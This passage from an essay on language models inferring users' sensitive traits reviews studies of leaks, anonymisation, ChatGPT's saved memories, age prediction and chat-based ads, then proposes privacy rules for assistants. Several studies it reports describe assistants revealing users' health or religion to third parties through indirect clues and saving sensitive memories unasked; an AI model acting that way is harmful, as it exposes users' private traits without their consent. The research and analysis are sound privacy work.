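The experiments also leave out people who write little. The Reddit users in Du and colleagues' study had posted 857 comments on average, and the researchers acknowledge that their method works less well on people who are not active online. This limitation may matter less for AI assistants, because someone who uses one every day for work and private questions can produce a great deal of text in a year and may write more candidly than in a public forum.

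A better test would recruit people whether they are healthy or ill and ask them about their actual traits. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) uses part of this design. The researchers installed an app on participants' own phones, showed them what a language model inferred from their data, and asked whether it was accurate. This can reveal when a model attributes a trait to someone who lacks it. It is less useful for finding traits the model missed, since participants respond only to the inferences they see.

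### What an assistant's messages give away

An assistant can also reveal a trait to someone else while helping its user. Huang and colleagues tested this in InferPriv (October 2026) by having a second model guess the trait from the assistant's reply. Each of ten invented users had 27 ordinary notes in memory, and the researchers added three notes pointing to one trait. The traits were type 1 diabetes, high blood pressure, pregnancy, insomnia, irritable bowel syndrome, gout, Judaism, Islam, financial distress and low income. The test had 950 cases, covering ten kinds of request, from booking a hotel to arranging a company dinner.

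The researchers counted a leak only if the request could be met without acting on the sensitive notes. They ran every case with a basic instruction to personalise the reply, and again with an added instruction not to overshare.

| Model | Reply names the trait, basic → added instruction | Reader guesses it within three tries, basic → added | Tasks completed, basic → added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% → 0% | 40.8% → 25.2% | 95.1% → 94.8% |
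| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% → 0.9% | 26.1% → 16.2% | 90.9% → 90.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% → 0% | 19.4% → 16.3% | 92.0% → 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% → 2.9% | 55.7% → 27.4% | 97.5% → 96.2% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% → 14.7% | 61.3% → 37.4% | 97.1% → 94.8% |

The added instruction barely reduced the number of completed tasks, but replies still contained indirect clues. Requests for less salt revealed high blood pressure, requests for fully cooked food and an aisle seat revealed pregnancy, and a need to be back before sundown on Friday revealed Judaism. Letting GPT-6.1-Sol reason for longer made it less likely to name the trait under the basic instruction, but had little effect on how often the reader guessed the trait under the added one.

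Deleting the diagnosis from memory did not help either. The researchers rewrote the notes to remove the trait's name, for instance by listing insulin and glucose monitors without the word "diabetes". With the added instruction, the reader's first guess was right in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% for the original notes. A provider that blocks only notes naming an illness would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

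The test is severe in some respects. The reader is a model instructed to look for private traits, whereas a hotel clerk may never wonder why a guest wants less salt. Both of the assistant's instructions also tell it to use its notes to accommodate the user's needs, which encourages it to mention them. But the leaks can happen without anyone having bad intentions, and a recipient who keeps the message can analyse it later.

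### Removing the clues

Staab and colleagues tested whether users can protect themselves by running a text through commercial software that masks names, places, dates and similar details before they share it. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86% to 55%, because regional slang and other hints remained. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% for the traits that were easiest to infer and from 69% to 62% for the hardest, although the hardest group contained no more than 20 answers.

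More recent methods use a language model to rewrite the text. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, compared five approaches on two collections of Reddit-style texts. Their own method identifies the writer's purpose, then removes clues that do not serve it. The first figure in each cell is the share of traits a model could still infer, and the second is a usefulness score on which the original text scores 100.

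| Approach | PersonalReddit texts | SynthPAI texts |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 65% / 100 | 61% / 100 |
| Masking names, places and dates | 41% / 83 | 50% / 81 |
| Paraphrasing | 61% / 63 | 58% / 53 |
| Rewriting with feedback from a model that tries to guess | 37% / 79 | 33% / 72 |
| Rewriting that weighs privacy against meaning | 42% / 84 | 47% / 85 |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 35% / 92 | 41% / 92 |

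Simple paraphrasing damaged the text most and gave almost no protection, so wording is not the main thing that exposes traits. Among the best methods on the SynthPAI texts, rewriting with feedback from a model that guesses traits left the fewest exposed but lowered usefulness by 28 points, while Shen and colleagues' method lowered it by 8 points and left more traits exposed.

Averages hide large differences between traits. On the PersonalReddit texts, Shen and colleagues' method cut the share of correct guesses about location from 59% to 10%, but accuracy stayed at about 74% for income and was still 73% for sex. The usefulness score is also limited because two thirds of it measures how many words the new text shares with the original, and it does not test whether an assistant could still answer the writer's question.

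The woman with the tablets needs the rewritten question to mention her medicine, because otherwise the assistant could not warn her about grapefruit. But the tablets are also the best clue to her illness. Rewriting suits public posts better, because a person can often drop an incidental detail from a post without losing anything.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out a more basic limit of rewriting in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*. The model can still guess, and its guesses will often be right when a trait has only a few possible values. They therefore combine rewriting with a short addition to the text that makes a model decline to infer anything about the writer, which they find by automated search. On open models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, this cut correct inferences from about 50% to below 5%. The rate can fall that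 low because a model that refuses to answer cannot make a lucky guess.

The search needs access to the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, so only the rewriting could be used for closed models such as GPT-4o. The researchers report that the method carries over well to other models, but anyone who noticed the added text could delete it. For models that answer regardless, they developed a version that steers the model towards a false trait. This could mislead a stalker, but it could also lead an assistant to give bad advice, since a drug warning, for example, depends on correct information about the user.

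All of these methods rely on writers to protect their own privacy. Providers could instead train models to refuse requests to profile someone. In the 2023 study, however, some providers' models never refused, and Google's refused most often, at 10.7% of requests. Many of Google's refusals seemed to be triggered by upsetting topics in the comments, such as domestic violence, rather than by the invasion of privacy. Yan, Liang and colleagues add that weakening the reasoning behind these inferences would also make models less useful.

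### When nobody asks for an inference

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the model to infer traits. An assistant normally has instructions to help its user, and a model that can infer an illness on request may not do so when answering a question about fruit.

Some evidence comes from comparing models' answers to different users. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) varied subtle markers of identity in users' questions and found that race, gender and age consistently influenced the replies, even though nobody had asked the models to work out who was writing. Models applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities who described the same symptoms, and recommended lower salaries for non-White applicants than for White ones. They were also more likely to adapt factual answers to a conservative outlook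 when the user seemed older.

*DAIQ* (2025) addresses a harder case, in which a question contains no explicit demographic information but a model may still attribute a gender or race to the person asking, based on the topic or tone. The researchers call this "silent personalization".

Different answers do not prove that a model has inferred anything about the user, because a word common in a certain kind of text may shift the reply without any intermediate estimate of the writer's race or age. Holmov and colleagues provide better evidence of inference. They altered a model's internal estimate of the user and saw its answers change, though they used small models. The effect on the user may be the same either way, but the distinction could matter legally. Someone who receives worse advice because of her dialect has a complaint about discrimination whether or not the model inferred anything,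 while a complaint under informational self-determination is easier to make if it did.

Tests that send questions straight to a model also leave out much of the text it would receive in a product, such as the provider's instructions and notes from earlier conversations. Either could make the model more or less likely to infer traits without being asked than it was in the experiments.

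## What deployed assistants record, and what their users accept

The company behind an assistant decides what the assistant saves about users, which traits to estimate deliberately, and how else to use the results. Outsiders can rarely observe these decisions, but users can help, because Article 15 GDPR entitles them to a copy of their data.

### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes how 300 ChatGPT users requested their histories from OpenAI in this way and donated them to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Abhisek Dash and colleagues, ACM Web Conference 2026) examines the memories ChatGPT saved about 80 of them. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Almost three quarters were men, and nearly all lived in Europe or the United States. The researchers found 2,050 memories for 65 of the 80 users. In the conversations that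 produced these memories, about one message in eleven led to a memory.

Users had rarely asked for these memories to be saved. The researchers searched the messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget" and found requests for only 84 memories, or 4%. The search would miss requests worded differently, but it is unlikely to have missed most requests. OpenAI's policy allows ChatGPT to save useful details without a request, but not sensitive ones, such as health, race or religion, unless the user asks.

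Even so, 7% of the memories contained sensitive data, and 54% of the 65 users had at least one such memory. Health was the most common subject, and 35% of users had a memory about it. These figures are rough because GPT-4o sorted the memories. When two researchers checked 100 of them by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time, so the true share of sensitive memories could be well above or below 7%.

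The researchers classed 28% of the memories as personal data, but a lawyer would probably count more. Under *Nowak*, any statement about an identifiable user qualifies, so "User likes Nirvana" is personal data once ChatGPT saves it to her account. The CJEU also defines sensitive data broadly. One memory recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of limited access to doctors and a lack of money. It mentions no illness, but under *Lindenapotheke* a certain probability that the user is ill may be enough to make it sensitive data.

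The researchers also found that 52% of memory entries recorded people's feelings, wishes, plans or beliefs. Nearly three quarters of these recorded a desire, which includes ordinary preferences, and 14% recorded an emotion. Most were therefore less intimate than the 52% figure might suggest, but some were quite personal, such as a note that someone had felt lonely despite having friends and family. Article 9 does not list loneliness, though an advertiser could exploit it as easily as an illness.

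Most memories repeated what users had said. GPT-4o compared each one with the user's history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported ones may have been correct, drawn from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see. The inferences the researchers quote are mild. For example, when a man asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, ChatGPT noted that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. The researchers measured sensitivity and inference separately, so we cannot tell from their figures how often ChatGPT saved an illness that a user had only implied.

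What the data do show is how often a passing remark became a lasting record. Informational self-determination covers such storage as well as inference.

The researchers also built a tool, Attribution Shield, that warns users about what a message might reveal and suggests a different wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94% of the reworded messages no longer attributed the sensitive information to the user. The woman who asked about grapefruit could reword her question this way and still get her warning, though the name of the medicine would still be a clue.

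### What a model associates with a name

Users can read and delete saved memories, but not the traits that a model associates with their names, whether it learned those traits in training or infers them from the name. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) presents a tool for checking such associations. The tool tests claims such as "X lives in Lisbon" on a model in several wordings and estimates how strongly the model connects the name with each answer. In the main study, 303 residents of 19 EU countries entered their names, chose traits from a list of 50 and judged GPT-4o's guesses.

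GPT-4o's top guess was right 45% of the time. For 11 traits it was right at least 60% of the time, including sex (94%), sexual orientation (about 83%) and native language (about 77%), though names often reveal sex and native language anyway. The count of 11 is generous because it includes two traits with very few participants. One is the number of people the participant had killed, which GPT-4o got right for seven of eight participants, and the other is awards received, which had data from only three.

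The result for sexual orientation looks more serious. A model that guessed "straight" for everyone would also score well, but the researchers found that accuracy stayed fairly high for less common answers, including gay and lesbian. Some of those groups were very small, and they call the analysis exploratory. GPT-4o identified none of the nine medical conditions and only three of about fifteen political outlooks. It was right 61% of the time about traits that participants had seen or put online, compared with 32% for other traits, so training data may explain some of its success.

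Participants regarded only 4% of the outputs as privacy violations (10% for sexual orientation), and 68% felt neutral. Yet 72% wanted popular language models to erase or correct personal data generated about them. These answers are compatible if informational self-determination is the power to decide how one's data are used, because someone can want that power without feeling hurt by a particular use. Several participants justified their answer by saying that the data were theirs and the decision should be too. The question was also easy to agree with because it included no drawbacks.

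Staufer and Morehouse recommend treating an output as personal data if a model consistently produces it about someone, whether or not it is true, but not if the output changes from one query to the next. This test would avoid part of the dispute between Hamburg's data protection authority and the European Data Protection Board, because it depends on what a model reliably produces and not on what its weights contain.

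### Estimating age on purpose

Some deployed products infer personal traits deliberately. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (20 January 2026) announced a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. If the system estimates that the user is, ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence and sexual role play. The system considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user discusses. The estimate can override the date of birth a user has given, and ChatGPT applies the restrictions when the system is unsure.

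Age is not sensitive data under Article 9, but the system illustrates how a provider might justify an inference. Protecting children is a legitimate aim. Asking for a date of birth would be less intrusive, but a child can enter a false one. OpenAI also tells users about the estimate, shows them the resulting category in their settings and gives an address for objections. The woman with the tablets has none of these protections if an assistant infers her illness while answering a question.

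An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager must verify her age to lift the restrictions. She does this through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or an identity document. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. Persona deletes the material within seven days and passes only a date of birth or an age estimate to OpenAI, which then stops predicting her age. She therefore has to provide exact data to correct a guess based on vague signals, as the woman might have to do to correct a false note about her health. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate, so it is hard to judge whether the burden on adults is proportionate.

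### Chats and advertising

In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see. Someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups or ads for boots. Meta promised not to use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or union membership to show ads. The announcement includes no such promise about recommended posts. MacRumors (2025) reported that users could avoid the change only by not using the assistant, and that it did not apply in the EU or the UK at launch.

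OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026 for users of ChatGPT's free version and its cheaper Go subscription. In August, it announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) that ads would follow in 31 European countries. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system matches ads to the current conversation and, if the user has switched on personalisation, can also use past chats and memories. Advertisers receive totals, such as views and clicks, and never see conversations or memories. This prevents disclosure to advertisers, but purpose limitation also restricts OpenAI's own reuse of conversations. OpenAI says it does not place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics.

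Past chats contain much more about a user than memories do. In the conversations Dash and colleagues studied, GPT-4o found personal data in about 61% of the messages that had not led to a memory. A user who deletes her memories but leaves her chat history available may therefore remove only a small part of the evidence about her.

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) requires consent for personalised ads. Users who refuse can pay for a subscription without ads, use a free version without ads that has lower limits, or see "generic" ads. Generic ads still depend on the current chat, and OpenAI's legal basis for them is its legitimate interests. That basis cannot justify processing sensitive data, so the legality of generic ads depends heavily on how well OpenAI keeps sensitive conversations out of the ad system.

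A filter for health topics would probably catch the woman's question about her tablets, but it would be less likely to catch her request to move an appointment or her email about being tired. Yet on the simple calculation, the last two messages raise the probability that she is ill from 17% to 95%. OpenAI's descriptions don't make clear whether its ad system could combine such clues. Keeping ads away from sensitive conversations protects users, but it also requires software to judge what their messages reveal in order to decide which conversations are sensitive.

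### Whether users can tell what a text reveals

Inference would be less of a problem if people could foresee what their words reveal and decide what to write accordingly. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested whether people can foresee this, using 240 adults in the United States. Each participant read four short texts from SynthPAI, the dataset of invented online comments, and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of eight traits. Only one of these traits could be inferred from each text.

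Participants identified that trait 48% of the time. Random answers would have been right 40% of the time, because two of the five possible ratings counted as a yes. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). They also suspected inferences that the texts did not support. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

The researchers then revealed the trait and asked participants to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28% of the attempts worked, compared with 50% when ChatGPT received a simple instruction to do the same. One text described a ghost in Munich's Residenz palace. ChatGPT changed this to "a famous palace", and a model could still infer Munich. One participant hid the city by calling the palace a local ghost story spot and changing the text's executed monarch to a man. Most people paraphrased, which often left the clue in place. Replacing specific details with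 general ones, or making them ambiguous, worked more often.

The study is limited because participants judged other people's invented comments, and none of the traits concerned health, sexuality or politics. Participants also knew the study was about privacy, so ordinary users, who are not looking for hidden inferences, might do worse.

This evidence weakens Mainz's suggestion that users who know about inference may have waived their rights over it. The study's participants knew that a model could infer something but often could not tell what. Knowing in general that models make inferences is therefore a poor reason to treat someone's message as permission to infer a particular trait.

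Once participants knew what a model could infer, 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four traits they saw, and 28% were not concerned about any. Concern hardly differed between traits, perhaps because the texts were not about the participants.

### Which inferences people mind

In a study by Monteiro and colleagues, eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States uploaded their chat histories to a tool that extracted facts, drew inferences from them and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Each participant chose six inferences, and the tool added six that it classed as especially sensitive. One participant received only eleven, so the study produced 215 ratings.

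The average comfort rating was 3.97 out of 5, and participants reported much more interest than distress. One compared the experience to reading a journal. Still, 14 of the 18 gave at least one inference a comfort rating of 1 or 2.

Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when those inferences also surprised them. They gave an average comfort rating of 1.74 to the 23 inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, and 3.17 to the 12 they found intrusive but expected. When one woman read that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute the conclusion, but she had not expected anyone to reach it from her conversations.

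Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, but they did not always want an assistant to have accurate information about them. One person used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember family or emotional matters. Mistakes also caused discomfort. The tool treated a detail from a job advertisement as a fact about the participant who had pasted it in. In another case, it inferred an interest in acting from ideas that someone had brainstormed for a business course. Participants were in effect applying purpose limitation, without using the term, when they objected that they had shared such material to complete a task, not to describe themselves.

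Comfort also depended on who would use the inference and for what:

| Use of the inference | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform improves conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers show relevant ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Outside tools take actions for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

The ratings fit contextual integrity well, because people found the same conclusion more acceptable with one recipient than with another. But each question paired a recipient with a purpose, so the study can't separate their effects. This matters for ChatGPT's ads, where OpenAI uses the information and advertisers do not receive it. People who dislike advertisers learning about them might accept this, but people who dislike ads based on their private conversations would not.

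The eighteen participants were familiar with AI and willing to upload their chats, so they cannot represent users in general. The researchers' tool shows what a model could infer, which may differ from what ChatGPT infers or saves. Since surprise caused much of the discomfort, a user who has never seen an inference about herself may be comfortable only because she does not know about it.

### Whether people hold back

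In its Census judgment, the Court predicted that people who cannot tell what others know about them will hold back. Some of the best-known evidence concerns state surveillance. In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance in June 2013, and that the longer-term trend also changed. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Both studies measured behaviour rather than self-reports. They support the Court's prediction where the observer is a state, although changes in the news may explain part of the decline.

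The evidence on chatbots is thinner and points partly the other way. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), researchers asked chatbot users where they thought their data went, explained how providers stored the data and used them for training, and asked whether this changed what they would share. According to Wang and colleagues, the study found that users sometimes remove sensitive details before sending a message, but often miss some because the work is tedious. Staufer and Morehouse cite research in which people rated conversations with chatbots as more sensitive than email or social media. Other people still disclose health, financial and legal matters to chatbots, and the donated ChatGPT histories contain plenty of health information.

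This could mean that the Court was wrong about users of assistants, or that those users do not yet know enough to be deterred. The Court had in mind people who adjust their behaviour because they suspect that someone is keeping a record, whereas the participants in *Beyond PII* could barely tell which trait was at risk. If so, telling users what an assistant infers, as data protection law often requires, might cause some of the self-censorship that worried the Court. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study was startled to see how much she had shared with OpenAI, but the researchers did not check whether she shared less afterwards.

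People who withhold information are also hard to find in these data. A person who decides not to ask about her medicine leaves no message, and people with embarrassing chats are less likely to donate them. The name audit may contain an example. In a preliminary survey of 155 people, medical conditions and phone numbers were among the traits that worried respondents most, but when a later group could choose what to test, fewer than 3% chose either. They may not have wanted to enter such information, or they may have been more curious about what GPT-4o would output for other traits, such as eye colour.

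A better test would tell a random half of an assistant's users what it can infer from their messages, then compare what the two groups ask over the following months. None of these chatbot studies did this. The test should also count the questions people stop asking, because a user who doesn't mention her medication protects her privacy but misses the warning not to take it with grapefruit.

### What surveys can settle about a right

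Whether an inference interferes with a right does not depend on how most people feel about it. The Constitutional Court found that the census questions interfered with the right without asking whether residents minded them. Rights also protect people whose concerns the majority does not share. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, one participant found an inference about legal records and gender identity "a little bit of a violation", especially in the current political climate. The high average comfort rating does not resolve that objection. It also cannot replace the explicit consent for a specified purpose that Article 9 requires.

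Evidence about users matters more when a provider tries to justify an interference. If the provider relies on legitimate interests, the GDPR assessment depends partly on what people could reasonably expect when they handed over their data, which researchers can measure. Researchers can also test whether people understand what they are consenting to, and the results of *Beyond PII* suggest that a general notice about inference would not be enough. They can use donated histories to check whether a provider follows its own policy on sensitive memories. An experiment could test whether an assistant needs those memories by comparing its answers with and without them. If users get equally good answers without a health note, for example, the provider can hardly call the note necessary.

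What companies do can change what people expect. Most people now expect websites to track them, and users of assistants may also come to expect inferences about their health. If courts relied on expectations alone, a practice could become lawful merely because companies had continued it until people got used to it.

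## Rules for model behaviour that could follow from the right

Courts apply informational self-determination to authorities and, through the GDPR, to companies. A language model has no legal duties of its own, but its developer decides how it should behave, including whether it should mention the woman's probable illness, save it, or let it show in an email to her manager. Developers could therefore build parts of the right into the rules they train their models to follow.

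### What developers publish now

OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave in the Model Spec, a public document with examples of good and bad replies. Nobody can override its "root" rules in a conversation, but businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can change many of the others, and users can change some. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the document. The rules described here come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 but no change to the privacy rules.

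One of OpenAI's root rules forbids the assistant to answer requests for "private or sensitive information about people", even if it is online. In OpenAI's examples, the assistant gives out a mayor's office number but not her mobile number, and it refuses to collect the home addresses of a company's employees. All the examples concern facts that someone has already recorded. OpenAI leaves open whether the rule also covers traits that the assistant infers, and the rule does not limit what the assistant may conclude about its own user.

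Other parts of the Spec rely on inference. OpenAI tells its models to use contextual cues and the user's history to interpret requests. If a user asks for the Giants' roster, which could mean any of three teams, and a saved note shows that she supports the San Francisco Giants, the assistant should give her that team's roster. It should also respond to signs of suicidal intent even when the user has not stated it. But it should not announce a diagnosis. If a user reports dizziness on standing up, it should explain the usual causes and when to see a doctor rather than say "You have orthostatic hypotension."

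Google comes closest to a rule about inference itself. Its Personal Intelligence feature lets the Gemini assistant draw on a user's email, photos and other Google data. According to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health", but will discuss such data if asked. The word "proactive" leaves the most important case open, because Gemini might comply by never mentioning an illness while still choosing restaurants to suit it.

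Anthropic publishes rules on what Claude may remember, separate from the constitution that sets out how it wants Claude to behave. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude does not by default store information about health, race, religion, politics, gender identity and "other similar areas", which presumably include sexual orientation, though users can choose to include these topics. It never saves government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status. These rules cover what Claude stores, not what it infers while answering. It is also unclear whether they would stop Claude from saving separate notes about grapefruit, Thursdays and tiredness, none of which names an illness, though together they might suggest one.

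According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, OpenAI's privacy terms also promise that it does not process sensitive personal data "for the purposes of inferring characteristics about a consumer". The promise does not clearly cover inferences from ordinary data, such as a request to move an appointment, or inferences that the model makes in passing. The CJEU, by contrast, applies Article 9 whether or not a company intended to learn a sensitive trait.

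### Six candidate rules

No court has set rules for what a chatbot may say, so the rules below extend the legal principles rather than state the law. They cover only sensitive traits, because an assistant that could infer nothing about its user could hardly understand a request.

| Principle | Candidate rule | Case that strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Use a clue only for the request it came with | A drug interaction that only an earlier conversation reveals |
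| Control over disclosure | Do not volunteer a sensitive trait | Signs of a suicidal crisis |
| Control over disclosure | Do not save one without asking | A user who seems to be a child |
| Control over disclosure | Do not let one show in messages to others | A meal that a kitchen has to adapt |
| Transparency | Say on request what the assistant has inferred, and correct it | A user who wants a profile of herself |
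| Protection of third parties | Do not guess the sexuality, health or politics of a named private person | A journalist studying a politician |

### Keeping clues with their requests

One rule could be that an assistant uses personal details only for the request they were given for. Suppose a woman mentions her tablets when asking about grapefruit. If she later asks the assistant to move her Thursday appointment, it needs only the old and new times, not the information about her tablets. Treating each request separately would prevent the assistant from combining such details to infer more about her.

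Taken literally, the rule would also stop the assistant from remembering which baseball team she supports, and few people would want that. Exempting harmless clues would not work, because the Thursday appointment is one. A better rule would forbid the assistant from combining clues from separate requests to infer a sensitive trait.

Suppose she catches a cold three weeks later and asks which decongestant to buy. Some decongestants raise blood pressure, and her question about grapefruit suggests that she may be taking blood pressure tablets. An assistant that ignores the earlier conversation could leave out the warning she needs. But it can ask her, as a pharmacist would ask any customer, whether she has high blood pressure or takes other medicines. This question also protects users whose earlier messages contain no clue. As long as asking works, inferring her illness is not necessary, so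 it fails the proportionality test. OpenAI similarly recommends that an assistant shown a blurry photo of a pill bottle ask for the name of the medicine instead of guessing that it is ibuprofen.

An assistant ordering from an online pharmacy overnight cannot ask the user while she sleeps. If the medicine is for a cold, it should wait until morning. If waiting would be dangerous, it seems right to use the clue from her earlier conversations and tell her afterwards. Even this exception is legally awkward, because the GDPR's exception for vital interests applies only when a person is physically or legally unable to consent. The provider would have to ask in advance, for example when she first lets the assistant buy medicines, whether it may use her earlier conversations to check for drug interactions.

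### Speaking up about a trait

If the woman asks for help with her email about tiredness, the assistant should not begin its reply with "Given your heart condition". She may not have one, and a colleague may be looking at her screen. She loses little under this rule, because the assistant can give her the same information in general terms. It can say that grapefruit affects several medicines for cholesterol and blood pressure, and she can check whether the warning applies to her.

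Staying silent about an inferred trait would be much worse in a suicidal crisis. In an example from OpenAI, a user who has lost his job and cannot pay his rent asks where to buy a rope. OpenAI wants the assistant to express concern for his safety and point him to professional help. It considers it a violation to offer sympathy and then direct him to a hardware store. The assistant has to act on a health-related trait that the user did not state.

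An exception is easy to defend here because a life may be at stake and the conclusion goes only to the person it concerns, whereas the Samaritans' Radar app alerted other people. Suppose one in twenty people who send such a message is in danger. For each person who needs a helpline, the assistant will offer one to nineteen who don't, and most of them will lose only a moment. If the assistant called the police each time, it would send officers to those nineteen people's homes unnecessarily. The exception should therefore cover what the assistant says to the user but not allow it to tell anyone else.

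In a less clear example from OpenAI, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants to fly to Iceland the next day. OpenAI regards this as a prominent sign of mania and wants the assistant to suggest rest and a conversation with a professional before it searches for flights. The user may be ill or just excited. The recommended reply does not mention mania. It refers to the lack of sleep, which the user did mention, and says that the decision may be impulsive. An assistant can often raise a concern by starting from what the user has said.

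### Saving a trait

Asking before saving works well for facts that users have stated but badly for inferred traits, because the question "May I save that you probably have high blood pressure?" reveals the inference the assistant was not supposed to volunteer. Users would have to give general permission beforehand. Anthropic's memory setting works roughly this way. Saving sensitive topics is off by default, and according to Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*, users who turn it on see a notification each time Claude saves one. They can then edit or delete the note.

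A complete ban on saving sensitive traits would go too far. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports Anthropic's example of a gluten allergy that should influence recipe suggestions. Someone with that allergy has good reason not to want to repeat it each time they ask for a recipe.

A plain note about a trait may reveal less than a collection of details. Huang and colleagues tested messages to third parters, comparing a bare statement such as "The person has type 1 diabetes" with records that described the condition in context. When GPT-6.1-Sol was instructed not to overshare, the reader's first guess at the trait was correct in 14.0% of cases for the bare statement and 21.0% for the records. The researchers suggest that the details give the model more material to work into its replies. A user can also find and delete one clear sentence more easily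 than a dozen remarks about snacks and medical supplies.

The rule is harder to apply when a user seems to be a child. A user might mention homework, a class teacher and a bedtime, then ask for a romantic role play. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduces rules for users aged 13 to 17, which include refusing to take part in sexualised role play. The assistant can refuse within the conversation without saving anything. But if it keeps no record, the child can start again the next day without mentioning homework.

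Asking a child for permission to save an age estimate would defeat its purpose, since a child who wants the adult version will say no. The provider could instead save only a restricted setting on the account and discard the remarks about school and bedtime. It should tell the user about the setting and let an adult contest it, as OpenAI does with its age prediction. Adults who write simply, perhaps because they have a learning disability or are using a second language, are especially likely to need to contest it.

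The assistant can often avoid estimating a user's age by giving an answer that suits both adults and children. When a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, for example, OpenAI recommends an answer that keeps the magic alive without quite lying, because a parent may be asking with a child listening. This approach doesn't work for sexual role play, because no version of it is suitable for children.

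### Messages to other people

If the woman asks for an email explaining her tiredness to her manager, the assistant should leave out the tablets and the Thursday appointments. OpenAI already tells its models to treat private content from users as confidential by default and not to disclose it even in forms "that could enable reconstruction". A request for low-salt food fits that description, because a reader can infer high blood pressure from it. Writing the rule down has not been enough, since models in Huang and colleagues' test still let such clues through.

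Huang and colleagues propose a filter that gives the assistant only the memories a task requires, or a second model that removes revealing details before a message is sent. They also propose that, if some risk remains, the assistant should explain it and get the user's approval. The explanation can name the clue instead of the trait, for example by saying that the message mentions salt and that readers may draw conclusions about the sender's health.

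Some messages have to reveal personal information to serve their purpose. A user who keeps kosher and has to attend a company dinner needs to tell the kitchen. The assistant could still help her choose between asking for a certified kosher meal or a fruit plate, which reveals less but may leave her hungry. She should make that choice, since the right lets her decide what to reveal and does not require secrecy.

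OpenAI warns that requests to confirm trivial actions can train users to confirm everything automatically. The assistant should therefore ask for approval only when a message would point to a sensitive trait and vaguer wording would not meet the need.

### Answering "What have you inferred about me?"

An assistant can truthfully list the notes it has saved and the earlier conversations it can see, but it cannot reliably report what it concluded while answering a particular question, because a model's account of its own reasoning may leave out cues that influenced it. If the woman asks what it has worked out about her health, its reply will largely be a new inference. An honest assistant would separate what it has stored from what a reader might conclude from her messages, and admit that it cannot tell which of these conclusions affected its earlier answers. Google's promise is narrower and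 easier to keep. Gemini tries to show which of a user's sources it used, and the user can correct it or ask for the answer again without personalisation.

Correcting an inference should be simple. If the woman explains that the tablets are her father's, the assistant should accept this without asking for proof and stop treating her as ill.

OpenAI's rules hinder this kind of transparency. Some of its models write out reasoning that users see at most as a summary, and OpenAI lists this hidden reasoning among the information the assistant may have to keep confidential. It says that the reasoning may contain unsuitable content and that competitors could benefit from it. Neither is a good reason to withhold a sentence such as "the user probably has a heart condition" from the person it describes.

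A user might ask the assistant to read a year of her conversations and describe her personality, health and political views. Refusing on privacy grounds would use her own right against her. Most participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues were curious about such inferences. The paper also describes general user models, programs that turn records of a person's activity into statements about them for assistants to use silently. A profile that she requests and reads gives her more control than one that works in the background.

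The assistant should still state how uncertain each conclusion is, show the messages it is based on and save nothing unless the user asks. It should also leave out her sister's depression, because the user's consent does not cover her sister. Under OpenAI's rules, the user could override the default against diagnosing users in conversations about mental health, but only a business customer can change the rule against giving definitive medical advice.

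The person typing may not be the account holder. A jealous partner who picks up the account holder's unlocked phone could ask for that person's profile, and the model would have no reliable way to detect this. The provider can ask for a password before the model gives the profile.

### Guesses about someone else

If a manager pastes an employee's emails into an assistant and asks whether she is hiding an illness, the assistant should not guess. It could offer to help him ask her whether her workload is manageable.

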